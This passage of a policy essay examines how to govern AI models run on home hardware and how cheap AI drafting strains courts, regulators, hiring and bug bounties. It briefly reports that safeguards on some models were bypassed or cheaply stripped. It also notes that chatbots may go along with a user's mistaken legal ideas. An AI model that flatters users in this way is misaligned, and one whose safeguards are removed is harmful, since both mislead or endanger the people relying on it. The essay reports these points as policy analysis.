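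Some of the duties would make little sense for a hobbyist anyway. The EU's code of practice for developers asks them to divide responsibility for risk into four roles, including ownership and oversight, and to give the people in those roles enough staff, money and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how a company's management should arrange this. Someone who retrains models alone at home would have to fill all four roles, including overseeing their own work.

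### Why compute seemed easy to control

Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the case for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large collections of chips are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Chips are also excludable, meaning a seller can refuse to supply someone, whereas an idea or a file is easy to pass on. Officials can count chips, and only a handful of companies make advanced ones or the machines that produce them, so a government has few firms to deal with.

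Rules for AI companies and data centres work well for training, because large training runs need too many chips to hide in a home. Suppose a developer trains for 100 days on Nvidia H100s and gets 40% of their advertised speed. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 chips, which would cost nearly $900 million.

The workshop's machine draws 800 watts and does the day's bookkeeping in a couple of hours, so its electricity use looks much like that of someone playing a video game. Sastry and colleagues didn't expect to govern computers like this, and recommended exempting small-scale computing from controls.

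*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that compute also limits how many instances someone can run. It suggests that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, should check who their customers are, watch for suspicious activity and be ready to shut down models that are causing harm. A person who wanted to run 10,000 bookkeeping-sized instances on her own hardware, at seven to a card, would need about 1,430 computers, which would cost $8.6 million and draw more than a megawatt. The electricity company would notice that, and the cloud company could notice if she rented the chips instead. So controls on compute still work against very large operations, including those that use open-weight models, but not against 10,000 people who each run a few instances.

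### How abilities slip under the thresholds

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of AI training becoming cheaper. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model, so the biggest spenders can stay ahead. Training a program that recognised 93% of the pictures in a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

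A dangerous ability would therefore probably appear first in a large developer's model, which the rules cover, and some years later in models they don't cover. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by an estimated factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. At those rates, an ability that now takes 10^26 operations to train would take 10^25 after 17 months to four years. After two to six years, it would take no more compute than was used to train the workshop's model.

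Developers can also make a small model more capable by training it on a large one's answers. Neither threshold counts the compute used to run a model, so an owner who lets a small model reason for longer or try a task many times stays outside the rules, however much the results improve.

Compute thresholds are starting to cover a lot of models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would pass 10^26 operations. The median projection was 10 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure was 61 if investment stalled and 528 if it boomed. The projection leaves out retrained versions of existing models, and including them would raise the numbers.

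Europe's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers even more models. A study by the group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. On the median projection, 160 would still be fewer than the number of models above 10^26 operations worldwide by then, though not every developer will sell in Europe.

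Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models to supervise, but it would leave the home models even further outside. Lowering it to 10^24 would bring in the workshop's bookkeeper along with many less capable models. At least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 by May 2025. No amount of training compute seems to separate the dangerous models from the rest for long. A definition based on ability, like the one in the American order, avoids some of this. But if it always means the most advanced models of the day, the rules will stop covering models with a dangerous ability as soon as better models arrive.

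### Switching off a hosted model and removing a downloaded one

Two events in 2026 show how much depends on who has the file.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

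The government had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to point out security flaws in software. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. If the claim is right, the ability that worried the government was still available in other models after the order took Fable 5 away.

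The order did lead Anthropic to train a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also refuses harmless requests more often. Anthropic could install the filter for every customer at once because every request passes through computers it controls. Nobody could have done the same for the copies of Kimi K2.7 on other people's machines.

The American order disclaims any power to require licences. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that it still amounts to compulsory approval, since OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government could press OpenAI because the company runs the model and wants to stay on good terms with Washington, but a hobbyist with a copy of somebody else's weights has less to lose by refusing such a request.

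In November two committees of the US House of Representatives reported on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They looked mainly at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the committees warn that removing such models once they are established will take several years and cost billions.

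That estimate comes from a comparison with network equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace. In the foreword to the report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen say that replacing AI models "can take months of work". Finding the models is harder than replacing them. An engineer can see a Huawei radio on a mast, but someone can download a model once, retrain it, rename it and build it into another product, and its buyers may never learn where the model came from.

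The chairmen also report that the safeguards on the newest model from Zhipu, maker of the GLM models, can be removed for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An American competitor says the model matches some of the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. A competitor may exaggerate, but a US government institute judged Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Zhipu is on an American export blacklist, which makes it harder for the company to buy American technology but doesn't stop Americans from downloading the models it publishes.

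The committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to have companies list the AI models inside their products. Those measures could reach DoorDash, which has lawyers and auditors and is easy for regulators to find, but they would hardly reach the furniture workshop.

### The case for open weights

People who worry about open weights often describe them as a gap in the rules, but that gap also protects whoever has the file. A business that relied on Fable 5 in June lost it because of a letter to another company about a problem the business had nothing to do with. A business using a downloaded model would have been unaffected. This mattered more to firms outside the United States, since the controls were aimed at foreigners.

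The House chairmen have a similar worry about depending on China. They report that Beijing has considered withholding China's best models from foreign users, and that some Chinese licences now require large businesses to negotiate terms. But someone who already has the weights can keep running the model whatever Beijing decides and would miss only later versions, while a customer who rents a model could lose access to it.

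As Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, open weights also let outside researchers examine a model instead of relying on the developer's claims. They also let firms keep clients' confidential information in the office, and they limit how much power a few developers can gain. Limiting that power may matter more than anything else if AI becomes able to do most desk work.

Many supporters of open weights also think the argument about danger is weaker than it looks. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) ask how much a released model adds to what people could already do with search engines, other software and earlier models. By that test, withdrawing a model that finds the same software flaws as ten others achieves almost nothing, and it may do harm because defenders lose a tool while attackers use something else. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's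 advisers on the subject recommended monitoring the risks from open weights without restricting the weights.

The history of encryption offers some support for doubting that they can. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and investigated Phil Zimmermann, whose email encryption program had spread around the world. By 1996 it had moved most commercial encryption to looser controls. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that AI will go the same way, because a trained model is a file that anyone can send in seconds, whereas chips are heavy objects made in a few factories. Encryption went on to protect ordinary shopping and banking, so successful restrictions would have done a good deal of damage.

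The main argument against publishing weights is that the developer can't take them back. If it delays a model that turns out to be harmless, people lose a few months' use, but if it publishes one that turns out to be dangerous, every copy stays dangerous. Encryption is a poor comparison because it mostly protects its user, whereas a very capable model can also help its user attack others.

That answer applies strongly to a model that can do something dangerous that no downloadable model can do yet, but barely to later models with the same abilities. Most open-weight releases, including small models for home use, add no new dangerous abilities, so a sensible policy would leave them alone and concentrate on the few that do. However, the least cautious developer sets the standard for everyone, because once one company anywhere has published a more dangerous model, others add little risk by publishing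 theirs.

### Testing models before release

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published, so the best time to test it is before release. Testers would have to remove its safeguards first, since any later user could do the same. They could find dangerous abilities in the model, but they would miss changes hobbyists make later. A developer abroad might also refuse to take part.

Testing barely affects customers' privacy, because the testers don't need to see what customers do. But it favours large companies, since a start-up pays about as much as they do for the same tests, and a month's delay hurts a start-up more.

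An article in Just Security, a website on law and security, argues that America's voluntary testing scheme should be compulsory, because a voluntary one can't bind developers who don't want to take part. Another article there notes that the president would need an existing law or a new one to compel them. Anthropic also wants binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers. It already does much of this testing, so such rules would cost it less than they would cost a newcomer.

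### Waiting before publishing the weights

Pilz and colleagues propose that developers give the weights of the most advanced models only to vetted researchers, at least at first. The delay would allow time to find out what the models can do and to strengthen whatever they could break. It would also prevent every misuse that requires having the weights, for as long as every capable developer took part.

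AI companies probably wouldn't all agree to wait a year before releasing open-weight models, because Chinese companies publish most of the best ones, and these are only months behind the closed models. If American companies waited and Chinese ones didn't, Americans could still get the same abilities on their own computers, but from a supplier their government trusts less. In the meantime users would have to send more of their data to hosted services, and those services would face less competition.

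American politicians are mostly promoting open models rather than restricting them. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) raises the concern that firms have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. The government therefore wants companies to give away more good models, while also asking to see the strongest models before release. These aims are compatible if the free models are well behind the frontier, but such models may not draw many customers away from Chinese ones.

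### Controlling chips

Export controls and customer checks in data centres can slow the training of new models and make it harder to run millions of copies of them. In 2023 the United States even restricted sales of a gaming card, the RTX 4090, to China, and Nvidia made a slower version for Chinese customers. Such restrictions limit what a country can buy, but they don't reveal what a person who owns a card is doing with it.

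To control home use, the government would need hardware that reported its owner's activity or blocked unapproved programs. Checking customers who rent 10,000 chips invades little privacy by comparison. Monitoring every gaming computer would be among the most intrusive things a democracy has tried, and design mistakes could lock people out of harmless software. It would also help the few chip makers and software companies that got approval. Sastry, Pilz and their colleagues argue for controls on large amounts of compute, and the case for controls doesn't seem to extend to smaller amounts.

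### Rules about what people do with AI

A law can also regulate how a model is used rather than the model itself. Fraud, for example, is still illegal when someone commits it with a model on a desktop computer. The EU AI Act has special rules for uses such as choosing job applicants, and they would apply to a workshop that did this with a model run at home. But most of these rules won't apply until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products won't apply until August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. People who use AI for personal purposes are mostly exempt.

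Supporters of open weights tend to prefer this approach because it doesn't stop anyone from publishing a model. It does fairly little harm to competition among developers, although it gives small businesses more paperwork. Whether it protects privacy depends on whether the authorities wait for complaints, as they mostly do with fraud, or search people's computers for offences.

The weakness of a rule about use is that the penalty comes after the harm. Such a rule helps when somebody can find the offender and a later penalty is good enough. It helps less against an anonymous attacker abroad, or when the harm is so large that no penalty could make up for it.

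### Checks where AI needs money or an identity

An AI running at home can write anything, but it needs a bank account to collect a deposit and an account with an advertising company to advertise. Banks and advertising companies already check many of their customers, and they could use those checks to enforce the register of AI agents that Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh discuss.

This would catch much fraud, because most fraud has to bring in money at some point. It wouldn't stop someone who only wanted to do damage, or who took payment in cryptocurrency. Pilz and colleagues recommend a similar check for dangerous biology, in which companies that make DNA to order screen the orders they receive. Screening works even if everybody has the same AI, because software can't make a physical substance by itself.

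The drawbacks are that people have to identify themselves more often and a few payment companies gain more power to shut a business out. A mistaken refusal could close a one-person company overnight. Identity checks might also have let Anthropic cut off only the people the June order covered. But each extra check on hosted AI gives people another reason to run a model at home.

### Getting defences ready first

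Better defences work against every attacker, including those who use models that no rule covers. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the large developers use their lead to find and fix weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which does this for software, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws before the June withdrawal. The withdrawal briefly took the tool away from some of the defenders using it.

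The most advanced models keep their lead only briefly. If the competitor's report is right, Zhipu's model caught up with Mythos Preview on some tasks in five months. Epoch AI finds that models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card match the leading models' benchmark results within a year. Testing the leading models early would help defenders use that time better by showing them which abilities to prepare for.

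In some fields, attacking is much easier than defending, and Pilz and colleagues think biology may be one of them. In those fields, governments would have to restrict the ability itself or the materials an attacker needs. Defences can also be intrusive. Protecting people from manipulation by AI, for example, might require monitoring their private messages. If a few companies have the best defensive models, they decide which organisations to protect first.

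Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, either. According to the House chairmen, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 with the help of a freely available AI tool running on a Chinese model. Banks have security departments, but the owner of the furniture workshop puts off updates because the computer is busy with the invoices, and she may need her AI bookkeeper to install them overnight.

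## Which public institutions depend on human effort being costly?

Anyone can complain to a regulator, comment on a proposed rule or apply for a job, usually for free. Offices can offer this because writing takes work. Few people will spend a weekend on a complaint unless the matter is serious, so a regulator gets a manageable number and can assume that the senders care. If an AI instance can write the complaint in a minute, effort no longer limits the number of complaints or shows that the senders care.

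Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model how people decide whether to sue. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, suing makes sense if:

chance of winning alone × value of the claim > cost of drafting

American federal courts charge a $405 filing fee. Suppose a claim is worth $5,000, the claimant has a 30% chance of winning, and drafting takes 40 hours at $30 an hour. Suing costs $1,605 and brings in $1,500 on average, so the claimant doesn't sue. If AI cuts the drafting to four hours, the cost falls to $525 and suing is worthwhile. It also becomes worthwhile for someone with a 12% chance, who can expect $600, so cheaper drafting encourages weak claims as well as stronger ones.

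### One office and one graphics card

Suppose an office gets 1,000 filings a month and has just enough staff to handle them. Someone with a grudge and a computer like the furniture workshop's tells the AI instances running on it to write 1,000 more. At 2,000 words each, the new filings come to 2.7 million tokens. Even if the instances wrote ten times as many tokens, including their notes and reasoning, the card would finish in about 17 hours and use $2.40 of electricity.

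If someone sends 1,000 bulk filings to an office that processes 1,000 a month, everyone who files afterwards waits an extra month. Doing this on each of 20 working days would cost the sender $48 and bring the month's total to 21,000 filings, including the usual 1,000. The office would end the month with a 20-month backlog. It would need ten full-time clerks just to identify the bulk filings, at five minutes each.

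The office would be just as overloaded if 20,000 people each sent one filing about a real grievance. In that case nobody would be abusing the procedure, and turning people away would defeat its purpose.

### Lawsuits by people without lawyers

The best figures come from American federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, counted non-prisoner civil cases in which somebody had no lawyer. These averaged 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022 and reached 41,490 in the year to September 2025, rising from about 11% to 16.8% of civil cases. By May 2026, people without lawyers had filed 29,323 suits that year, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). Cases in which somebody has no lawyer take about as long as before, but the number of motions, orders and other entries in their first 180 days rose by 158% per court.

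It is harder to show that AI caused the growth, because chatbots became available to everyone at once. Zhang and colleagues used prisoners, who presumably have little access to chatbots, as a comparison group within the same 89 court districts. Relative to prisoners' cases, the share of other cases involving someone without a lawyer had risen by 6.6 percentage points by 2025, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. The increase was large where someone has to write a complaint from scratch. In civil rights cases, for example, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 26% to 38%. California's small-claims courts, which use a one-page form, had no increase in filings. (The researchers work for an AI company, micro1, but their court data are public.)

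Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that household debt and weaker federal enforcement could explain the rise instead. Debt seems the weaker explanation, since people who fall behind on debts usually get sued, and Shah and Levy found that nearly all the growth came from people who were suing. Weaker enforcement is harder to rule out. Zhang and colleagues' estimate was only 1.5 points in 2024 but jumped in 2025, when the Justice Department's civil rights division froze new lawsuits and the federal consumer bureau dropped or rolled back dozens of cases. That could have pushed people outside prison into suing for themselves, and a comparison with prisoners wouldn't separate this effect from AI's. AI probably explains a good part of the growth, but nobody has established how much.

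Software that detects AI writing can't establish whether AI is causing more lawsuits. Shah and Levy's detector flagged 1% of sampled federal complaints in 2023 and 18% in early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, but one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. And someone who used AI to write a complaint might have sued anyway.

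There is less evidence from other countries. In its latest financial year, Australia's Federal Court assigned judges 861 cases brought by people without lawyers, up from 477, but EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) notes that the court's figures don't link the increase to AI.

### Job applications, manuscripts and bug reports

Recruiters now handle about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026). AI is only one possible cause, because job sites also let people apply with a click.

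There is better evidence that AI has made applications less informative. In April 2023, the job site Freelancer.com gave some of its paying members a tool that writes a cover letter for a particular job. Before then, employers were more likely to reply to letters that closely matched the job. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that this link weakened by 52% after the tool appeared, including for letters written without it. Employers paid more attention to applicants' past work on the site, which may make it harder for newcomers to find work. Overall hiring and pay didn't noticeably change.

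Tailored letters had been useful because able workers found them easier to write. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, simulated the same site with letters that carried no information. Employers then had little information except price, and the most able workers tended to charge more. The most able fifth were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Because the simulation removes the signal completely, these figures show a possible risk more than they measure an actual effect.

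Publishers noticed the problem early. Shah and Levy recall that the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily closed to submissions in February 2023 after receiving five times the usual number. Academic reviewers use AI too. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites an estimate that AI had written or substantially changed 6.5% to 16.9% of the text of reviews for AI conferences soon after ChatGPT came out. The estimate doesn't measure how many papers authors submit, but it suggests that overworked reviewers use AI to save effort, as authors do.

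The clearest case of AI ending a procedure is the reward program at curl, a free data-transfer tool maintained by a small group. From 2019, the project paid people who reported security flaws. If a reward is $1,000 and a careless report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning it, the report is worth a dollar on average. Few people would spend a day writing a report for that amount, but many would spend a few cents on computing to have AI write it.

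Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, asked people reporting bugs to declare whether they had used AI. LWN reports that this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning these people failed because they could open new accounts. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the project announced that it would stop paying for bug reports on 31 January 2026. The vast majority of AI-generated reports had been nonsense, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*. But Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, as *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes, so a ban on AI would have excluded some useful reports.

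### Procedures that count heads

One person, one vote works partly because it takes about 18 years to produce another voter. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2021) points out that the rule fails if software minds can vote and also be copied, since whoever can afford the most copies can win. The copies could run one after another, each just long enough to vote, so a single graphics card could run enough of them in a day to outvote a town of 10,000. The town could ban copying or make all copies share one vote, but it would then have to decide which instances count as the same voter.

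No country lets AI instances vote, so the more immediate danger is that they pose as people. Electoral registers protect elections fairly well because each ballot must match a listed name, but public consultations often have no such list.

Until September 2026, the US government's website for comments on proposed rules had a field for how many people a comment represented and added that number to the public total. Anyone could enter up to 999,999, so inflating the count required no AI. When researchers tried it, one rule's count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day (Marcum and Haddad, 2026, *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*). Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a rule about federal grants when the true number was about 164,000.

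*How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) explains that federal agencies have to consider the arguments in public comments, but not the number of comments. Elected officials may still care about numbers. In June 2025, air regulators in Southern California voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* (Takemura) reports that staff later contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of those knew nothing about their letters, but five replies are too few to judge the whole batch. The firm behind the campaign sells AI tools for personalising messages but denies using them here, and the regulators never established that AI wrote the comments.

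Real people who let AI write their comments could also mislead an agency. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments by an OpenAI model with human comments on 558 sets of proposed rules. About 30% of the points people made opposed the rule outright, compared with 5% of the model's, which mostly asked for changes. If people ask a model for a comment without telling it what they think, and submit what it writes, officials may see much less opposition than there is.

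### People who had these rights only on paper

A sole trader may have the right to appeal against a tax bill, but an appeal isn't worthwhile if an accountant would charge more than the bill. A customer who lost $20,000 on a kitchen could sue, but a lawyer's fees might take much of what he recovered. The effort of making a claim deterred time-wasters, but it also deterred people like these who had good claims.

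AI seems to be bringing new people into court. Cases where at least one side has no lawyer have risen, but cases with lawyers on both sides haven't fallen, so most of the newcomers probably wouldn't otherwise have hired a lawyer. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) also found that complaints with signs of AI drafting came disproportionately from first-time filers.

There is little sign so far that people who use AI to sue without a lawyer win. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* reports that plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI cited more legal authorities, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. The people who used AI may have had weaker cases. Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's data more hopefully, as showing that people without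 lawyers now lose slightly less often and settle slightly more.

One reason for poor results is that a chatbot may accept a user's mistaken idea of the law and build the whole case on it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) considers this the most likely failure. An AI as good as a competent lawyer would correct the mistake. It would also tell many people not to sue, as lawyers do now, so courts might get fewer hopeless cases for each good one. But people who wanted to overload an office would ignore that advice.

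### Keeping the queue short

The table returns to the office that receives 20,000 bulk filings a month on top of its usual 1,000.

| Response | What the sender would need | Who else it might shut out |
|---|---|---|
| A $10 fee | $200,000 a month | People with no money to spare |
| A $50 deposit, returned unless the filing is abusive | $1 million until the office decides | Poor people, and anyone unsure whether their case is good enough |
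| Two filings a month per verified person | 10,000 people's identities | People without documents, people afraid to give their names, and charities that file for many clients |
| Two filings a month per account that belongs to a unique human | 10,000 borrowed or rented accounts | People without the right device, or unwilling to have their eyes scanned |
| AI that sorts the filings | Writing that gets past it | People who write unusually or in a second language |

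A fee stops bulk senders more reliably than it stops individuals with something at stake. Federal lawsuits rose despite the $405 fee, although courts can waive it for people who can't pay. A refundable deposit is fairer to people with good cases, but they still have to find the money first and trust the office to return it.

Limits per person treat rich and poor alike, provided the office can tell people apart. Curl's experience shows that limits per account aren't enough. Freelancer.com uses both a limit and a price, with six applications a month for free and 100 for $8.95, yet jobs there averaged about 51 applications each in 2023. The Southern California regulators are considering human verification for every comment, according to Planning.

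Proof of personhood is meant to show that an account belongs to a human who has no other account, without revealing who that person is. It would therefore protect whistleblowers better than a passport check. One method scans a person's iris, which is hard to fake but also hard to replace if somebody steals the data. Proof of personhood shows only that a human opened the account, and that person could let an AI use it or rent it to someone else. A register of AI agents wouldn't stop this either, because cheats wouldn't register theirs.

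Screening filings with AI requires nothing from the sender, so it is the easiest response to introduce, but its mistakes add up. Suppose an institution receives 1,000 genuine filings and 20,000 bulk filings a month. A filter that caught 95% of the bulk filings would still let 1,000 through, doubling the staff's work. If it also rejected 2% of the genuine filings, 20 people a month would lose their chance to be heard without anyone having read what they wrote.

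Recruiters already use AI extensively. About 63% of American applicants have had an interview with an AI system, Axios reports, but only 21% of recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people. Nearly 60% told LinkedIn, though, that AI was helping them find candidates they would otherwise have missed, according to Fortune (2026). Governments have less freedom than employers to use AI in decisions because they usually have to give reasons for them. Former federal officials warn in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) that courts may overturn rules that agencies used AI to make.

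Limits per person would do little for federal courts if most of the new cases come from people suing for the first time. Those courts need more capacity, and only Congress can add judges. Some judges have begun to set limits of their own. In October 2026, a judge of British Columbia's appeal court warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). Others are trying AI themselves. By April, more than 60% of American federal judges had used it at least once (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*). If AI summarised the papers and checked the citations, a judge could hear more cases, but each person who sued would still have to wait for some of that judge's time.
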